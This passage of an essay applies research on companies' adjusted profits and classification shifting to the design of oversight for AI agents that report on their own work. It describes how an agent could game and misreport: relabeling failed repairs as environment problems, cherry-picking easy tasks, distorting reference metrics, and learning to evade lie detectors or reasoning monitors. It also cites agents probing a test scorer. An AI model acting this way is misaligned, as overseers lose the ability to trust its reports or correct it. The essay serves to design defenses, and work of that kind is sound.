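DXC's case is a useful precedent for a legal duty on the organisation that operates the agent, because the SEC charged negligence and didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors. An operator could similarly be liable for running an agent without protected records or checks on its exclusions, whatever the agent intended. As in DXC's settlement, the most useful part of the penalty might be an order to build the missing controls.

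## How a capable system could comply and still mislead

When a rule blocks one way of flattering a figure, anyone who still wants to flatter it will look for another. US companies appear to have done this after the SEC regulated adjusted profits. They generally excluded fewer ordinary costs, but they seem to have kept excluding some of them under a label that attracts fewer questions.

The best evidence comes from *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008), which covers 104,954 company-quarters from 1998 to 2004. About half fall before mid-2001, by which time the SEC's concern was public, and half after. Each $1 excluded should be associated with no expenses over the next four quarters if the cost is a true one-off, and with $4 if it recurs in full every quarter. Before the SEC intervened, each $1 excluded was associated with 55 cents of later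 expenses, and afterwards with 24 cents.

Kolev and colleagues also found 28 companies that had regularly excluded costs before the intervention and never did so afterwards. For these companies, each $1 of exclusions had been associated with $1.71 of later expenses. The companies that stopped reporting adjusted profit were therefore mostly ones whose adjustments had been hard to defend.

### Costs that moved to a better label

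The improvement looks less impressive when special items are separated from other exclusions. Special items are costs that a company presents as unusual or infrequent, such as a restructuring. Other exclusions include research spending and the gradual write-off of purchased assets. Each $1 of these other exclusions was associated with $1.73 of later expenses before the intervention and $1.07 after it, but special items got worse.

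The size of that change depends on which controls the calculation includes. In the main version, before the intervention, $1 of special items went with 56 cents of extra operating profit over the following year, since a restructuring may well make a company more profitable. After the intervention, it went with only 27 cents. With a different set of controls, $1 of special items had almost no connection with later profit before the intervention but predicted 20 cents of later expenses after it. Both versions suggest that companies were classifying more ordinary costs as special. Special items were also worst at the companies that had cut back their other exclusions, as one would expect if managers had moved costs from one group to the other.

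Accountants use the term classification shifting for moving an ordinary item into a category that the company may exclude. Borden, an American company, put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge, according to the SEC. McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, tried to find out how common this practice is. She built a model to predict each company's core earnings, or sales less the ordinary costs of production, selling and administration, and compared the predictions with 76,901 annual company results.

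Companies with large special charges had better core earnings than the model predicted. The improvement tended to disappear the next year, which fits better with companies having labelled ordinary costs as special for one year than with their restructurings having worked. McVay estimates that about 2.2% of special items were really ordinary costs, and as much as 16.2% where shifting helped a company meet analysts' forecasts.

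Classification shifting has few drawbacks for managers. Unlike bringing forward next year's revenue, relabeling a cost doesn't reduce next year's results. Total profit also stays the same, so auditors have less reason to object, and an invoice may be too vague to show which category the cost belongs in.

All these estimates have limitations. Kolev and colleagues took adjusted earnings from a database of analysts' figures instead of from company press releases, so part of the improvement may have come from analysts getting better at recognising ordinary costs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced other reforms at about the same time, including new requirements for boards and internal controls. Among 2,126 companies with nearly complete data, the overall improvement was small and not statistically significant, although special items still got worse. A long-running trend is a less likely explanation,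 because the same test on the preceding 26 quarters found no such changes.

Researchers also disagree about how to detect shifting. McVay acknowledges that one of her controls could bias her results, and Abdalla and Clubb offer a revised model to address this in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*. *A Theory of Classification* (Stecher and Penno, 2019) shows that the usual patterns can arise in a simple game in which nobody misreports. But *Classification Shifting: Do Managers' Real Actions Matter?* still finds shifting after allowing for companies that temporarily cut their spending. Cases like Borden and DXC leave little doubt that shifting happens at some companies, but the amount is uncertain.

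The overall improvement did not last either. Ashby and colleagues found that the median exclusion rose from 11 to 22 cents a share between 2013 and 2023, and that recurring items grew fastest. By then companies had less need to disguise recurring costs, because the SEC's staff had indicated in 2010 that companies could exclude some of them openly.

### The nearest route still open

Writers on AI safety call this kind of adaptation the "nearest unblocked strategy". The article of that title in Arbital, an online reference work, describes a system that judges X to be the best thing to do. If its designers penalize X, the system may switch to the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In the article's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they forbid every drug on the official list, it considers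 inventing a new one.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored very well on the system's own measure, so very similar behaviours are likely to score well too and may be just as dangerous.

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur when the system is searching for ways to reach a goal, the options are too numerous and complicated for anyone to describe them all, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loophole because anyone can check the other eight squares, but a written report on 200 software faults offers far more choices.

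An AI agent doesn't need to plan anything to mislead its overseers. If a developer trains it on their approval, the training searches for reports that they like, and could settle on ones that satisfy the duty to reconcile and still flatter the agent. A commenter on the article objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise some goal and then patch it with ad hoc penalties, because the approach is obviously doomed. This is a fair point about system design, but it doesn't rule out misleading reports that arise from training.

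Arbital recommends letting a system choose from an approved list instead of trying to ban everything bad. The SEC mostly does the opposite with adjusted profits, forbidding some adjustments and letting companies invent others. An overseer could approve, say, three reasons for excluding a case and attach to each a test that the harness can run. Every other case would count as unrepaired until a person approved a new reason. This would sometimes be unfair to the agent, because the first case of a genuine new obstacle would count against it, but a day's delay seems a minor drawback.

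### What the duty leaves open

An approved list of exclusions limits only what a system can leave out of its preferred figure. The system can still make its performance look better by influencing the reference metric, the choice of tasks or the wording of the report.

Distorting the reference metric does the most damage, because every other figure starts from it. The repair agent might make changes that pass the stored tests but don't fix the fault that customers complained about. The harness's count of 120 repairs would still be correct. Companies can similarly cut research to raise this year's GAAP profit at the expense of later income. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, August 2026) concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their test's scorer worked.

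Weak repairs may eventually lead to new fault reports. These count against the agent only if someone connects them to the old repairs, so the harness should link the two. Testing a sample of the repairs in ways the agent has not seen also helps.

Classification shifting leaves the reference metric unchanged, as when the repair agent passes off failed repairs as environment failures. Broad labels make this easier. McVay notes that a restructuring charge gives managers a lot of discretion, because ordinary severance pay looks much like severance pay caused by the restructuring. "Environment problem" is a similarly broad label, whereas "the environment stopped before the first test ran" is much narrower, and the harness can confirm it from its own log.

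The choice of tasks can mislead an overseer even when both figures are accurate. Suppose the agent repairs 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones. With 100 of each, it repairs 120 of 200, or 60%. If it also decides which faults go to a human team, it could pass on 50 hard ones and take 50 more easy ones instead:

150 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 150 repairs, or 75%

The agent is no better than before, yet its rate has risen by 15 points. It excluded nothing, so the reconciliation is blank. Someone other than the agent therefore has to set the list of tasks before the work starts, as with the metric. If the agent has to sort the faults itself, the overseer can count all incoming faults or ask for separate rates for easy and hard ones. If the overseer asks for separate rates, someone other than the agent should decide which faults are hard.

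The reconciliation duty hardly restricts the sentences around the figures. A system could write "The infrastructure team now has the details of the environment problem," which may be true but could leave the overseer thinking that somebody is fixing it. A program can't reliably detect a false impression, so the general ban on misleading reports has to cover such statements, and a person has to apply it.

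An overseer who decided from the figures alone would be protected from flattering language, but would miss a note that the repairs broke the login screen. A reasonable compromise is to let the prose make a decision more cautious but never less so. The overseer could then hold back a batch because of a written warning, but a reassuring explanation would not be grounds for releasing one whose figures fall short.

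### When pressure moves to the standard figure

Once overseers rely on the reference metric, an agent has more reason to distort it. A small model, invented for illustration, helps show when the duty to reconcile is still worth having.

Let q be the true quality of the agent's work. The report gives a reference figure of q + m and an adjusted figure of q + d, where m and d are the distortions. The overseer takes both figures at face value and puts weight w on the reference figure:

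estimate = w(q + m) + (1 − w)(q + d) = q + wm + (1 − w)d

The agent wants a high estimate, but distorting a figure costs it effort and may lead to a penalty. Suppose the costs are c_m m²/2 for the reference figure and c_d d²/2 for the adjusted one, so that a distortion twice as large costs four times as much. The agent then maximises

wm + (1 − w)d − c_m m²/2 − c_d d²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to each distortion to zero gives

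m = w/c_m and d = (1 − w)/c_d

Putting these values into the estimate shows how far the overseer is from the truth:

error = w²/c_m + (1 − w)²/c_d

Now set c_d to 1 and compare a reference figure that is hard to distort with one that is easy to distort.

| Weight on the reference figure (w) | Error if it is hard to distort (c_m = 4) | Error if it is easy to distort (c_m = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
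| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

An overseer who switches entirely from the adjusted figure to the reference figure cuts the error from 1 to 0.25 in the hard case, but raises it to 4 in the easy case. A badly chosen reference metric can therefore be worse than none. The main reason to insist that the harness recompute the reference figure from protected records is that this makes the figure harder to distort.

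The error is smallest when w = c_m/(c_m + c_d), which is 0.8 in the hard case and 0.2 in the easy one, so even an easily distorted reference figure should get some weight. But at this weight the agent distorts both figures by the same amount, 1/(c_m + c_d). The reconciliation shows only the difference, d − m, which is zero here. In the hard case, the overseer would see two figures that agree exactly but are both 0.2 too high. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either is right, and the overseer still needs a check from outside the report.

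The model is crude, since a real overseer might learn how much the agent usually exaggerates and subtract it. The model also treats c_d as fixed, but requiring the agent to itemise should make the adjusted figure harder to distort, because each exclusion then needs a label and a record. If c_d rises from 1 to 2, the error halves even for an overseer who looks only at the adjusted figure.

### Whether penalties teach honesty

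A developer could try to discourage distortion by penalising the model in training whenever a check catches a misleading report. The model can then avoid the penalty either by reporting honestly or by misleading in ways the check misses.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which of these happens. It used about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%.

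The experiment had three stages:

1. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which reads a model's internal activity.
2. They simulated people choosing the better answer in the remaining pairs, with help from the detector. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1.
3. They trained models on those choices and measured how often the models lied.

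Some of the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, because they had learned to lie in ways that the detector missed. On these scores, a model that lies indiscriminately earns less than an honest one if the detector catches more than a third of all lies. If the detector catches a share t, such a model earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average, compared with 1 point for honesty. The detector caught about 35% of lies at its most lenient setting and more than 99% at its strictest.

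Other models became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training strongly discouraged them from moving away from their original behaviour. The training method also mattered. The models that learned to evade the detector could try new answers during training and see how they scored. Models that learned only from existing pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. This fits Arbital's condition about search, since a model that doesn't try new answers is less likely to find a loophole.

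Cundy and Gleave also describe an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

Neither experiment tested a requirement to reconcile figures. Cundy and Gleave used fairly small models that already had some training in honesty, with a formula in place of human judges. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information the model had been given. "80% of actionable faults repaired" does not contradict that information, so a detector trained on outright lies might not flag it. Penalties could therefore work less well against selective reporting than they did against lying.

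Harsher penalties would help only up to a point. Suppose an undetected misleading report earns g points more than an honest one, and a detected one earns p points less. Misleading the overseer then pays on average whenever

(1 − t)g > tp

In the experiment, g was 1 and p was 2, so the break-even detection rate was one third. Raising p to 20 would lower that rate to about 5%, which should deter a model that can't tell which of its misleading reports will get through. But if the check never catches some kind of misleading report, t is zero for that kind and the size of the penalty makes no difference. A model rewarded in training for trying new things will tend to find that kind of report.

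Reducing g is more promising. An undetected exaggeration benefits the agent only because training rewards higher reported figures. If the developer scores the work from the harness's count and gives no credit for the reported figure, the agent has much less to gain from exaggerating. OpenAI applies a similar idea to confessions, which training rewards only for honesty. The developer should also keep at least one check out of training, so that it can compare a fall in detected breaches with a measure the agent never learned to avoid.

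### What an imperfect rule is worth

The duty can be useful even if some capable systems get round it, because the rule can still make it harder to mislead people.

Evidence from company reporting supports this. *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) examined adjusted profits after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Companies had become less likely to exclude recurring costs that analysts left in, and less likely to use exclusions to reach a target they would have missed on the analysts' figures. The reforms reduced the problem, but some companies still excluded particular recurring costs aggressively.

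There also isn't always a way around a rule. A company can't hide ordinary costs in a special charge unless it has one, and only 31% of the company-years in McVay's data included a special charge that reduced profit. Similarly, if the harness logs environment failures, the repair agent can blame the environment only in cases where the log shows one.

Companies may be a poor guide to very capable AI systems. A finance department has limited time to look for loopholes, while a training process can try millions of reports. If it finds a way for the agent to mislead the overseer without penalty, the reconciliation requirement won't prevent it. The requirement could even make matters worse, because people may trust a report more when it follows the required form. In Elliott's experiment, analysts relied more on an adjusted figure when it came with a reconciliation.

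An overseer can guard against this by checking what later happens to the excluded cases, as Kolev and colleagues did when they checked whether excluded costs returned. The repair agent fixed 120 of the 150 faults it worked on, or 80%. Once the test environment is running again, the harness can give the agent the 40 faults it had set aside. If the environment was the only obstacle and these faults are no harder than the rest, the agent should repair about 32 of them. Chance would usually move that number by no more than 5 in either direction.

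If the agent repairs only 16, the exclusion hid either failed repairs or unusually hard faults. The overseer can then examine those cases and stop accepting the label without evidence. An agent can work through 40 faults overnight, whereas an investor has to wait a year to see whether a company's "one-off" costs return.
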